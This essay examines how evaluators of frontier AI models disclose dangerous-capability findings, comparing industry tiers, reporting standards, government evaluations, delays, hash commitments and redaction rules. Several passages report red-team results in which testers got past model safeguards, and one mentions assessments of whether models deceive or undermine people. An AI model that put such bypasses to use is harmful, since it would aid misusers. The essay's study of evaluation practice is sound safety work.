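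Methods can matter nearly as much. AISI's best set-up for cyber tasks reached a 25% success rate with about 13% of the tokens its unoptimised set-up needed, so someone who copied it would pay roughly an eighth as much. But a reviewer who knows nothing about the method can't tell whether a poor score is due to a weak model or inadequate testing. AISI named the parts it had changed, such as the instructions and tools, without publishing the parts themselves.

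The Forum thinks publishing human scores alongside the model's probably adds no risk. That is mostly right today, because every frontier model AISI tests already beats the experts at troubleshooting, so one more comparison changes little.

### The Frontier Model Forum's three tiers

The Forum drew up its tiers after discussions with experts. They reflect its member companies' preliminary thinking, and the Forum describes them as precautionary. Evaluators should share information more widely only when they are highly confident that doing so won't create an information or attention hazard.

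The public tier includes the research question, the general field, an outline of the methods, the background of any human participants, the models tested, the main findings and the study's limitations. Evaluators should also publish one sample question from a benchmark, with any hazardous details, such as the name of a virus, removed. If the benchmark is already public, they should publish their full methods and results.

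The trusted tier is for government agencies, vetted researchers, other developers and important suppliers. It includes fully specified threat models (who might cause harm and how), detailed study designs and interpretation, and the techniques evaluators used to improve a model's performance. Many of the experts wanted those techniques in the public tier, but the Forum didn't find enough agreement. It suggests publishing only general principles or the effort involved, such as the number of hours.

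The private tier is for those who can act on the information, usually the developer and sometimes a government agency. It covers specific vulnerabilities, private datasets and the training data that made a model better at a biology test. Evaluators may share a vulnerability more widely once the developer has patched it, or after a set time (the Forum's example is 12 months). Until then, they can tell trusted networks that a model is exploitable, as long as they don't reveal which model or how.

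Nobody can patch an open-weight model once people have copies, so only the 12-month clock would ever run out, and the weakness would be just as usable when it did as at the start. By then the model would be a year old, and a stronger open-weight model would probably have replaced it. An attacker who wanted the best available tool would therefore have moved on, but one who needed only modest help would have no reason to switch.

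The Forum marks about half of its categories as dependent on the results. Some experts argue that evaluators should disclose more when they conclude that a model lacks a dangerous capability, because there is less to misuse and outsiders need to check the claim. When a model crosses a threshold, evaluators may publish little beyond the overall risk level.

Bostrom warned that clumsy suppression draws attention, and withholding details only for dangerous results can do this. Suppose a company publishes the subfield and a sample question for nine models, but only the words "high risk" for the tenth. Readers will conclude that the tenth test found something, and some will wonder what it was. A publisher can avoid this by deciding before it sees the results which details to withhold, and then withholding them for every model. Reviewers would then get less evidence about the nine safe models.

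### The rule on naming models

The Forum tells evaluators that reports should not "draw undue attention to especially vulnerable models", for example those that are especially good at producing harmful information and have inadequate safeguards. But it says evaluators should name a model if the results offer no insight that could significantly increase biological risk, or if the model is already publicly available.

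These instructions rarely conflict for an unreleased model, because the public can't use it and so knowing its name doesn't help a misuser. Once the developer releases the model, the name becomes useful to a misuser, but the exception for publicly available models also applies. The exception therefore covers nearly every case in which the warning would matter. The main cases left are models that only vetted users can get, such as Mythos 5.1, and models that will be released soon.

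A later passage in the brief says evaluators should not publish results indicating that a particular model has an exploitable vulnerability that could significantly increase biological risk. It makes no exception for models that are already public. An evaluator who finds that a popular chatbot gives dangerous biological help can therefore cite the brief to justify either naming the chatbot or withholding the finding.

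The most workable reading emphasizes the word "undue". An evaluator could report a released model's scores alongside those of the other models tested, but keep its weakness out of the headline and omit how to exploit it. That might keep some casual readers from noticing the weakness, since many people see only a headline. It does little to hide it from careful readers, because a table of every model's refusal rate shows which is weakest, however neutral the title.

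The Forum accepts that naming a public model may increase information hazards, but argues that it gives outside security experts a chance to reduce the problem. This argument is weak for a closed model, because only the developer can change the safeguards, and an evaluator can tell the developer privately. It is stronger for open-weight models, even though nobody can fix the downloaded copies. Many people use these models through companies that host them, and a host that knows about a weakness can add its own filters or stop offering the model. Regulators and businesses choosing a model for their staff may also want to know about the weakness, and none of these groups could act on a finding that didn't name the model.

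### The STREAM standard and the reports of spring 2025

McCaslin and colleagues ask for more detail than the Forum does. Their STREAM standard gives a report zero, half a point or a full point on each of 28 criteria. For full marks, a report must state the type of actor and the misuse route behind each test, and describe in great detail how testers drew out the capability, with example prompts where possible. The Forum would share a full threat model and most of the detail about methods only within trusted networks.

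The two approaches are closer than they seem, because McCaslin and colleagues don't mark a report down for omitting sensitive details if an independent body has seen them. The report must say so and include a statement from that body, which might be a government institute such as AISI. Reviewers then know that somebody competent has checked the method, without misusers learning it.

McCaslin and colleagues also show how to redact a sample question. In their mock example, they remove the pathogen, the relevant characteristic and every step of the model answer, but keep the four things an answer must cover and the question's difficulty percentile (54th). A reviewer can still judge whether the test is hard and relevant. A misuser still learns the type of task, so redaction removes the data hazard but leaves some of the attention hazard.

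Another of their criteria is that publishers predict how models will perform in the near future. These predictions would help governments prepare, but a patient misuser could also use them to decide when to try again.

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) compares the spring 2025 reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro with the standard, which McCaslin and colleagues had not yet published when the reports came out. The three reports were among the most detailed at the time. Of the standard's 23 criteria, eight were fully met by at least one report, another eight were only partly met, and seven were not met by any. No report included a sample question, full details of the methods for drawing out the capability, or a concrete statement of what evidence would have changed its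 conclusions.

Attention hazards could explain only some of these gaps. Reed and colleagues suggest that developers may have held back methods because they could help attackers or because they were commercially valuable. The missing sample questions are more surprising, because the Frontier Model Forum had put a redacted sample question in the public tier of a brief published weeks before the first of the three reports. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all belong to the Forum. The companies might also have worried that the questions would enter training data and spoil the test, though Reed and colleagues note that one question poses little risk. It is hard to see what a misuser could do with the evidence that would have changed a conclusion.

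Some omissions misled reviewers but hid little from anyone determined to find the information. The Gemini report compared the model only with earlier Gemini models. Reed and colleagues added human scores that other researchers had already published, and found that Gemini 2.5 Pro beat the experts on three of six tests and plausibly matched them on the other three. One comparison is rough because its human scores came from a harder version of the test. If Google had wanted to avoid drawing attention to expert-level performance, leaving out the human scores would have worked on casual readers. But Reed and colleagues don't report that Google had this motive, and a busy official would also have missed how well the model performed.

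In the o3 report, the choice of test hid an improvement. OpenAI used a version of a virology test with one right answer per question, on which o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59%. It wrote the report before the test's makers recommended a harder version that requires every correct answer, on which o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. A reviewer who relied on the report would have concluded that o3 was no better at virology than o1.

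The Opus 4 report described a private set of 33 questions about biological weapons but didn't print any, so readers couldn't tell whether the questions tested recall of facts or the ability to plan. That difference matters a great deal for the risk. Reed and colleagues suggest publishing a redacted example, as OpenAI had done in a study the year before.

These were only three reports from a period of about ten weeks, and the researchers who scored them had helped write the standard. Their impression is that reporting has become more detailed over time. For instance, Anthropic's 2026 system card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 gives the average expert score next to the model's on a virology test.

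### Unnamed and named models in government reports

A developer has to name the model in its own system card, but an outside evaluator can withhold the name. AISI has changed its approach several times. In May 2024, it published its first technical results, on five publicly available models that it called Red, Purple, Green, Blue and Yellow (AISI, 2024). Tech.eu's *AI Safety Institute releases LLM safety results* (2024) noted that readers did not know the models' names or whether the institute had tested the latest versions.

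AISI published almost everything else about the biology and chemistry tests. It described more than 600 private questions in four areas, compared each model's answers with those of human experts, and reported that the Purple model beat the experts at suggesting approaches to advanced biology problems. It also reported that the Green model complied with up to 28% of harmful questions when nobody tried to get round its safeguards, while most of the others complied less often. AISI gave each developer the detailed findings on its own model, a practice the Forum later recommended.

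Replacing model names with colours probably gave little protection. A handful of large companies made comparable models in early 2024, so anyone could have asked all the models the same question in an afternoon. When AISI used simple attacks, every model in its safeguard results answered almost every harmful question at least once in five attempts. Withholding the name mattered most for Green, which took the least effort to get harmful answers from, but a model that often complies when simply asked is also the easiest to identify by testing.

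A patient reader might have worked out which colour stood for which model. AISI had published each model's results on 95 public hacking puzzles, and its testing software was public too, so an outsider could have run the same puzzles on the likely candidates and compared scores. Few misusers would have bothered, since trying the models directly would have been quicker.

The colour labels did have drawbacks for everyone else. Users of Green had no way to know that their chatbot had the weakest safeguards. Its developer knew, but faced no public pressure to improve them. Any suspicion the result created also fell on the other developers.

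Later that year AISI and its American counterpart jointly published detailed evaluations of two named models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1. Raconteur compared these two with the 22 models that AISI had evaluated anonymously, and reported that AISI had identified several ways around Claude 3.5 Sonnet's safeguards. AISI again left the models unnamed in its trends report of December 2025.

In 2026 AISI returned to naming models. Its posts that year include evaluations of the cyber capabilities of Mythos Preview, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K3, and a September post about GPT-6 Astra's behaviour in simulated attacks. None of the 2026 titles mentions a named model's abilities in biology. That may be partly chance, but it would make sense as a policy. Organisations can install updates when they learn that a named model is good at hacking, but they have far fewer ways to respond to one that is good at biology.

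In its July post on open-weight models, AISI wrote that GLM-5.2 was the most capable open-weight model at cyber tasks when it tested them, and that safeguards had largely not got in the way of its tests of recent open-weight models. It also compared prices, which the Forum's tiers don't mention. One attempt at its simulated network attack cost an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2, compared with about $85 for the earlier Claude models that performed similarly. GLM-5.2 fits the description in the Forum's warning, a model that is good at a dangerous task and has inadequate safeguards, though the Forum wrote its brief for biology. AISI wanted to tell defenders how long they had to prepare. It could have done that by giving only the length of the gap, but without the model names nobody could have checked how it measured the gap.

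The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has always named the Chinese models it tests. It evaluated DeepSeek's models in 2025 and then Kimi K2 Thinking, which it judged only a modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1. In 2026 it found DeepSeek V4 Pro to be about eight months behind the leading American models, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*.

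Some of CAISI's reasons for naming models have little to do with misuse. Its tasks include assessing adversaries' AI systems and the state of international competition, and a report on competition has to name models. CAISI's results can also go unpublished for reasons other than caution. A former American official wrote in Just Security that CAISI tested DeepSeek-R1 within a week of its release, but the results were held for months because officials above the agency couldn't decide what to do.

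CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) comes closest to the Forum's dilemma because it covers biology. It names the model and compares its refusals with those of other named models. But CAISI kept the biology questions private and didn't name a subfield or a type of task. Its test measured whether the model answered and in how much detail, but not whether the answers were correct. A misuser therefore learns that GLM-5.2 refuses less often than American models, but not which tasks it is useful for. In 2024, by contrast, AISI described the field and the tasks but did not name the model.

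Some of CAISI's findings might discourage misuse. CAISI tried publicly known ways of getting round the model's safeguards, without printing them, and found that they often made the answers less detailed. The refusal rates matter mainly for people who can't or won't remove the safeguards themselves. But CAISI tested its own copy of the model, not the developer's online service, which might refuse more or less often, so the comparison is least certain to apply to the people most likely to be guided by it.

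UK AISI and CAISI published their joint report on Kimi K3 days before Moonshot planned to release the parameters, about the last point when public criticism could have improved the safeguards in the released version. They also ranked Kimi K3 against other models. On average, it reached step 17 of a 32-step network attack, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the best American models. It achieved the most serious kind of exploit on none of 41 tasks, while the strongest models did so on an average of 20.

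A ranking like that could steer an ambitious attacker towards the American models, where the developers can watch for misuse and ban users. It could also show a less ambitious attacker that the strongest downloadable model is good enough. The Decoder passed on both messages, reporting how far Kimi K3 trailed the leaders and quoting the agencies' statement that the model could attack small, weakly defended systems by itself.

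### When few models fit the description

Hiding a model's name works only if many models fit the rest of the report. The 25% chance in the example assumed five tries among 20 possible models. If the report also made clear that the model was one of the four strongest, a misuser could try all four, and the publisher would have given up the benefits of naming the model without protecting anything.

Most findings about frontier models are of this kind. If AISI had written about "the strongest open-weight model released in June 2026", anyone who follows the field would have thought of GLM-5.2. Opportunists are less likely to follow the field, so leaving out the name might have stopped a few of them. But it would not have stopped them for long, because journalists would probably have worked out the name and published it within days.

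The time and money each try takes also matter. Naming the right model helps a misuser little when trying every model costs a few dollars, as in Semgrep's tests. But if each laboratory trial takes a month, someone with four candidates would need 2.5 months on average to reach the right one, and knowing its name would save them a month and a half. That delay is real but short compared with the two years that al-Qaeda spent on anthrax without success. The results of a laboratory trial may also depend more on the person's skill than on the model's advice, in which case changing models would save even less time.

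The weaker the safeguards, the less an evaluator gains by withholding a system's name. AISI's experts took ten minutes to get past one system's safeguards, so anyone with the same skill could have tried several systems in an hour. The name would have helped a misuser much more if each system had taken seven hours to test and only one had safeguards that could be bypassed.

Hiding a name can work much better for an obscure model. Many developers publish modified versions of open-weight models, most of them little known. If one had lost its safeguards and was unusually good at a dangerous task, opportunists would be unlikely to come across it, and a report naming it could be the main way they found out. Reviewers would also lose less if the name stayed private, because few businesses or agencies would rely on that model. The evaluator could tell the website that hosts the file, which could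 take it down before many people copied it.

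## Delay, limited sharing and the cost of silence

Holding back a finding that others could rediscover keeps some readers from learning it for a while, and the delay helps only if somebody uses it to remove the danger or prepare for it. For example, privately telling a website about a dangerous model file helps only if the website takes the file down.

### What a delay can achieve

The value of a delay depends on what the developer does with it. In the invented example used earlier, publishing the finding gave it to about 10 opportunists who would otherwise have missed it, and warned about 100 small organisations. If the evaluator waits three months and the developer closes the misuse route in that time, the opportunists read about something that no longer works. If the developer does nothing, the same 10 people still get a working pointer, three months later. That saves about 30 person-months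 of risk, but the 100 organisations lose about 300 organisation-months of warning. Meanwhile, at a rediscovery rate of 30% a month, about three of the five specialists will have the finding before the report comes out.

What anyone can do in the meantime depends on where the weakness is.

| Weakness | Who can remove it | What a delay can achieve |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards of a hosted model | The developer, for every user at once | Time to close the route before publication |
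| Open-weight model before release | The developer, until release day | A chance to change or stop the release |
| Open-weight model after release | Nobody, though hosting companies can filter their own copies | A head start for hosts and defenders |
| Flaw in a program | The program's maker, then each user who installs the patch | Time to write and distribute the patch |
| Gap in the screening of DNA orders | The makers of the screening tools, if a fix exists | Possibly nothing |

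In computer security, people who report a flaw often start a countdown to public release, so that the program's maker can't ignore them. The US cybersecurity agency CISA may disclose a flaw as early as 45 days after first trying to contact the maker, whether or not a patch exists. *Five Things Not to Do When Discovering a Biosecurity Vulnerability* (Millett, 2024) considers whether this would work for software that screens orders for synthetic DNA. It might work for an ordinary bug, if the maker can fix it and distribute the fix in time. It may be a bad idea for a gap that would let someone obtain dangerous material, because there may be no patch, and the countdown would then end by publicizing a gap that was still open.

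A flaw in a hosted chatbot's safeguards is closer to an ordinary software bug, so a disclosure deadline makes sense there. For an open-weight model that people have already downloaded, a deadline puts no pressure on anyone, except perhaps on the developer to fix the problem in its next model.

Millett also worries about the unilateralist's curse, in which any member of a group can act alone, so the one least concerned about the risk decides for everyone. If five evaluators know that a chatbot gives dangerous help and four want to wait for a fix, the fifth can still publish. Evaluators therefore have a reason to agree on deadlines before they have anything to disclose.

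A delay doesn't need a fixed length. *Reducing Malicious Use of Synthetic Media Research* (Ovadya and Whittlestone, 2019), a paper on AI-generated video, audio, images and text, lists several ways to time a release. Researchers can set a date, review the decision every couple of months as defences improve, release weaker versions first, or wait for an outside event, such as someone else publicising the same technique.

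Publishing a rediscoverable finding adds less risk once the finding is already circulating, which is a reason to wait for an outside event such as a public rediscovery. But a misuser who finds the same thing will not announce it, so the evaluator may keep waiting while the finding is already in use. Reviewing the decision to withhold every two months avoids this problem, provided that the evaluator doesn't treat the absence of public rediscovery as a sign of safety.

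### Two cases from biology

In 2013, researchers identified what they believed was a new type of botulinum toxin, which existing antitoxins did not neutralise. They asked the journal to let them publish without depositing the toxin's genetic sequence in a public database, since the sequence could make it easier for someone to acquire the toxin. The journal agreed because no antitoxin had been developed.

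Lewis and colleagues argue that withholding the sequence may have increased the risk. Without it, few laboratories could work on an antitoxin or check the claim. Other laboratories later received the bacteria and, in a reassessment published in 2016, contradicted the original findings, including the claim about antitoxins.

The papers withheld the dangerous data but still created an attention hazard, because anyone could read that there was a toxin medicine couldn't treat. The people best placed to discover that this was wrong lacked the means to do so. A developer could repeat the mistake by announcing that its model poses a high biological risk and publishing nothing about the test. A misuser would learn which model to try, and a reviewer couldn't tell whether the alarm was justified.

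The comparison is limited because other laboratories couldn't rediscover the toxin without the bacteria, whereas anyone with an account can question a chatbot. Secrecy about a model would therefore do less to stop misuse, but it would also do less harm to reviewers. Lewis and colleagues also judge that the toxin could at worst become a new terror weapon, not cause a global catastrophe, because past weapons programmes found even very lethal toxins hard to distribute. That made disclosure easier to defend.

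The finding in their second case was easier to rediscover. In 2001 an Australian team researching mouse population control reported that a modified mousepox virus killed vaccinated mice. This raised the fear that someone could make smallpox resistant to its vaccine in a similar way. Another group at the same institution thought the result was predictable. The Australian government decided that publishing was safer, largely because another team might otherwise do a similar experiment without realising the danger.

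The formula for added risk counts only potential misusers, but this argument also counts honest people, such as a company that might stumble on a dangerous capability by building a product on a model whose weaknesses nobody has publicised. Lewis and colleagues are more cautious about mousepox than about the toxin. They think publishing the mousepox finding needed stronger reasons because the worst case was a threat to civilisation and the finding was a larger part of what an attacker would need.

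From these cases they conclude that publishers should disclose hazardous information in the way that most disadvantages plausible bad actors relative to good ones. They also suggest that information is more dangerous if it is the hardest part of the puzzle or can substitute for something that attackers lack. By this reasoning, a publisher should worry more about a finding that a model gives good troubleshooting advice than a finding that it recalls textbook facts, because attackers can already look up facts but often lack practical skill.

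Some of their suggested methods are less effective now, such as using jargon that scientists understand easily and not spelling out how someone could misuse a discovery. They warned in 2018 that this obscurity might not last as science became more accessible. Today a reader can paste a technical paragraph into a chatbot and ask for a plain explanation. They also suggest checking who gets access to the information, which doesn't depend on the reader's ignorance.

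### Sealed commitments

A publisher can also prove that it holds a document without revealing it, by using a cryptographic hash function. Such a function turns any document into a short string of characters, and the smallest change to the document produces a completely different string. The procedure has four steps:

1. The publisher writes the full report and computes its hash.
2. It publishes the hash with a date, and sends the report privately to whoever can fix the problem.
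3. After the fix, or at a deadline, it publishes the report.
4. Anyone can compute the hash of the published report and check that it matches the earlier one.

This relies on nobody being able to work out the document from its hash, or to find a second document with the same hash, which would let the publisher swap in a different report later.

Carlini and colleagues end their post with 15 hashes of reports and exploits for unpatched flaws that Mythos Preview had found. They promise to replace each hash with the document no later than 90 plus 45 days after reporting the flaw to the software's maker. For a flaw reported on the day of the post, 7 April, the deadline was 20 August.

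Carlini and colleagues acknowledge that a hash proves nothing about what is in the document, which could be empty. Until they release the document, outsiders have to trust them about the flaw as much as before. The hash helps expose a false claim only if the publisher releases the document as promised. A dishonest publisher could also publish hashes of several contradictory reports and later release only the one that turned out to be right. Carlini and colleagues reduce this problem by committing to release every document they listed.

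The list also has a label for each sealed document. One describes a flaw that bypasses a smartphone's lock screen, and others mention web browsers or cryptography libraries. Readers would learn nothing from a hash alone, so a publisher who wants credit for a finding has to reveal part of it. These labels are broad, and attackers already knew that browsers are worth attacking.

Sealing a capability finding would need more care, because the finding can be very short. In the earlier example of 20 models and 10 misuse routes, if an evaluator sealed a standard sentence naming the working pair, anyone could hash all 200 possible sentences and see which one matched. The usual remedy is to add a long random string to the sentence before hashing it and to keep that string secret until the seal is opened.

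Sealing a finding also leaves defenders unwarned, so they still need a private report or a public warning. It does protect the publisher's credit and later shows that the publisher knew of the finding by a certain date, which could matter if a developer denies having been told.

### Benchmarks with hidden answers

*Hashmarks* (Bricman, 2023) uses hashes to solve a related problem. A public benchmark on a dangerous subject would normally include the correct answers, and so would amount to a handbook. In a hashmark, the questions are readable but the answers appear only as hashes. Developers can test a model by hashing its answers and comparing them with the published hashes.

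Experts write questions and send them to an auditor with hashed answers. The auditor passes the questions to the other experts, who return hashed answers of their own. The auditor then drops any question that too few experts answered or whose hashes don't match. This lets the auditor check that the experts agree without seeing a correct answer.

This works only for questions with one exact answer, such as the standard name of a chemical, because two phrasings of the same advice produce different hashes, so it can't measure troubleshooting. The answers must also be hard to guess. Bricman proposes a deliberately slow hash function that takes one processor core about a minute per guess, so trying 10,000 possible answers would take about a week. But a model whose first 100 guesses usually include the right answer would cut that to under two hours.

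Bricman accepts that publishing hashed answers could help bad actors, since a matching hash confirms that a guess is right. This would help a novice in the same way as a published expert rating. Bricman aims to make guessing take too many resources to be attractive, and argues that a model which often guesses right already has some of the knowledge.

Bricman acknowledges that readable questions can draw attention to particular topics even though they contain no sensitive details, and quotes Zawahiri's remark about the enemy drawing al-Qaeda's attention to biological weapons. Slower hashing can't fix this. Openly hiding the answers could also provoke people to crack them, including some who only want to show off their skill.

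One of Bricman's remedies is to mix in many less sensitive questions, so that attackers don't know which ones matter. This makes the score harder to interpret. If a tenth of the questions are sensitive, a model could score 90% while failing all of them, or 10% while answering every one, though Bricman thinks such extremes very unlikely. Another idea is to encrypt later questions so that only a model that answers the first batch can read them, but this concentrates attention on the first batch.

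A private test avoids most of these problems because nobody outside sees the questions, but outsiders then have to trust whoever runs it.

### Publicity and pressure for fixes

Ovadya and Whittlestone point out that the remedies for different hazards can conflict. To limit attention hazards, researchers should be careful about describing malicious uses to journalists and others with a large audience. But some public concern may be needed before technology companies develop tools to detect cloned voices, or telephone companies make it harder to fake a caller's number.

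They also describe how a report can help a misuser who already knows about a capability. A scammer who sees that voice cloning would be useful may still have to persuade a superior to pay for it, and a convincing argument from an authoritative third party would help. Few sources are more authoritative than a government institute's comparison of models with human experts. Individuals acting alone don't need to persuade anyone, so this matters mainly for criminal groups and states.

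The outcry over the misuse of Grok advertised the tool but also led X to restrict it. It's hard to know whether a private complaint would have achieved as much. X could see the images itself, so it probably wasn't held back by a lack of information.

Publicity is less useful when the developer is willing to act. An evaluator who reports a weakness to such a developer and publishes after the fix gets most of the benefit of public pressure without drawing attention to the weakness while it can still be exploited. If the developer stalls, the evaluator can still go public. Most of the pressure comes from this threat, which is credible only if the evaluator is free to publish.

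Researchers also have limited control over how much publicity their work gets. Publishing quietly reduces the audience at first, but a result that looks important, as the horsepox experiment did, will soon spread beyond specialists.

### When suppression draws attention

Bostrom's warning about clumsy suppression applies most strongly to secrecy that starts late. Lewis and colleagues describe three ways a public argument over whether somebody should have released information can backfire. It can spread the information, reveal to bad actors which approaches experts consider most dangerous, and reward people who want notoriety or citations.

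The bird flu experiments show how a late attempt to withhold a finding can publicize it. In September 2011 the virologist Ron Fouchier presented work at a conference in Malta on making a bird flu virus contagious in a laboratory mammal. A second group had reached the same general conclusion by a different experiment. The American government's biosecurity advisers recommended against publication only after both groups had submitted papers, and by then an audience already knew that the result was possible. A moratorium on such research and a series of high-level government meetings followed, and these drew more attention to the subject.

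Lewis and colleagues don't claim that anybody misused the results, and they consider the arguments over publication largely unresolved. The advisers may still have been right to worry about the genetic details, which a conference talk needn't include, but it was too late to keep the idea itself quiet.

An evaluator can make the same mistake by publishing a finding about a model and then removing it. Archived copies remain, and readers can infer from the removal which paragraph mattered. If the text contains data that would directly help an attacker, removing it may still be worthwhile, since some people won't look for the archived copy. If the text only names a field, taking it down will probably draw more attention than leaving it up.

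### The case for publishing

People who discover a harmful use of a model and want to exploit it have good reason to keep it secret. If evaluators also keep quiet, defenders, regulators and users stay unaware of it while misusers who found it on their own can exploit it. This can last a long time in software, where attackers used the undisclosed flaws that Bilge and Dumitras studied for about ten months on average.

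The argument against silence is stronger when a finding is easier for others to rediscover. Torvalds relies on it when he treats any bug found with AI as already public. It is weaker when only a few specialists could find the capability unaided, but those specialists are also the people most likely to use it successfully, and silence leaves their targets unprepared.

Defenders often need much less detail than attackers. Carlini and colleagues withheld the details of most of the flaws they found, but still advised organisations to start looking for flaws with public models, install updates faster, and plan for software whose maker no longer supports it. They also recommended automating more of the response to attacks, because they expected more attempted attacks between a flaw's disclosure and its repair. Organisations could do all of this without knowing where the flaws were. Attackers could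 also learn from the warning that models had become very good at hacking, but it didn't give them access to the model.

Reports also let outsiders check a developer's conclusions. In *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* (2025), Zach Stein-Perlman, who tracks the safety practices of AI companies, argued that developers usually don't explain why strong test results should count as evidence of safety, especially for biological and cyber threats. A developer might have a good explanation that it considers too hazardous to publish, but outsiders can't distinguish this from having no explanation.

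Cotra (2026) makes a related argument about the risk of people losing control of AI in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*. The science is so young that companies don't make standardised claims an auditor could verify or refute, and there are no settled methods for measuring the danger. Cotra concludes that nobody can develop safety standards while relying on opaque judgment. Tests for misuse are further along, since evaluators can compare a model's answers with an expert's. But nobody has settled which score should count as dangerous, and people can't improve a threshold if they only learn whether a model passed.

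In *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities* (2023), AI safety researcher Paul Christiano argued that sharing information about what existing models can do reduces the risk from powerful AI, even though it may also attract more investment. He included test results, the tests themselves, and even small improvements in how to run a model if they were hard to separate from the results. The main risk he considered was that openness might speed up AI development, so his argument doesn't settle how much a biology result would help a terrorist. But it suggests that a publisher who counts only the harm from misuse will miss a large benefit, because governments and companies can respond sooner to a capability they know about.

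Private sharing can provide much of the benefit of publishing. An evaluator can tell the developer, a government institute and a few trusted researchers, as the Frontier Model Forum's tiers recommend. This works well when those people can fix the problem themselves, but badly when the finding needs to reach thousands of small organisations, or customers who might have chosen another product had they known. People outside the group also can't tell whether it has acted on the finding.

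The two sides would probably agree more often if they treated findings about biology and cyberattacks separately. The public can do little with a warning about a model's biological advice, so most of the benefit comes through governments, DNA suppliers and developers, and an evaluator can reach all of them privately. A public report is still the main check on whether they respond.

### Who may redact a report

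Whether readers can trust a redacted report depends on whether they know it was redacted, who redacted it and why. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to its safety work, because some of it could help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive. Anthropic therefore gives outside evaluators deep access and has them publish evidence and conclusions. Six people from METR now have access similar to an employee's.

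Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes under these terms. Anthropic can still require redactions of certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Earlier terms gave METR less protection. According to Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic could have blocked their review entirely or redacted any part of it. It made no redactions, and they changed none of their conclusions.

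A company's right to redact can still keep much of the evidence out of a published report. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic could redact any information that wasn't already public. METR shared its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it made the redactions to keep its confidential information from speeding up the work of rival developers. METR kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether any finding depended on the redacted information, and it published a table of the important evidence that it could and couldn't discuss.

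Some of those redactions were hard to describe without revealing the information. An evaluator who finds a serious biological weakness would have the same difficulty, since writing "we removed a paragraph about subfield X" would direct readers to that subfield. A description vague enough to be safe may give reviewers very little information.

An evaluator who has read the full text of a redacted report can give readers an independent opinion on the missing parts, though readers still can't form their own. METR saw the private version of Anthropic's August risk report. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the models were low, but thought Anthropic might already have crossed its own early warning threshold. For an earlier report on sabotage risks from Opus 4.6, METR (2026) judged the redactions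 themselves against four criteria, including their scope.

OpenAI announced similar arrangements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce on 16 November 2026, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The assessors publish their own results, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that the pilot appeared much more restrictive. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a four-month project for six people, and says OpenAI agreed to let Apollo publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the conditions for a six-week project.

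The METR assessments and the Apollo and Transluce projects concern how companies develop AI and whether models deceive or undermine people, not whether a model can help a terrorist. Anthropic also works with SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, but it gives METR more access and broader rights to publish than its other evaluators. There are good reasons for extra caution in biology, but these limits leave outsiders least able to check results in the field where they most need an independent judgment.

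California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires developers of frontier models to publish reports on them, but allows redactions needed to protect trade secrets, the developer's cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. Developers must describe the nature of each redaction and the reason for it, as far as they can without defeating its purpose, and keep the unredacted text for five years. The public safety ground is broad enough to cover an attention hazard.

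The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is voluntary. Companies that sign its safety and security chapter give the European Commission's AI Office a full report on each model that could pose systemic risks. They publish summaries where needed to assess or reduce the risks, and may leave out anything that would weaken their safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information. The AI Office thus gets the evidence left out of the public summaries without having to ask for it, whereas the Californian rule leaves the full text with the company. METR can tell the public whether a developer's conclusions depend on what it removed, but neither the Code nor the Californian rule requires the developer to do so.
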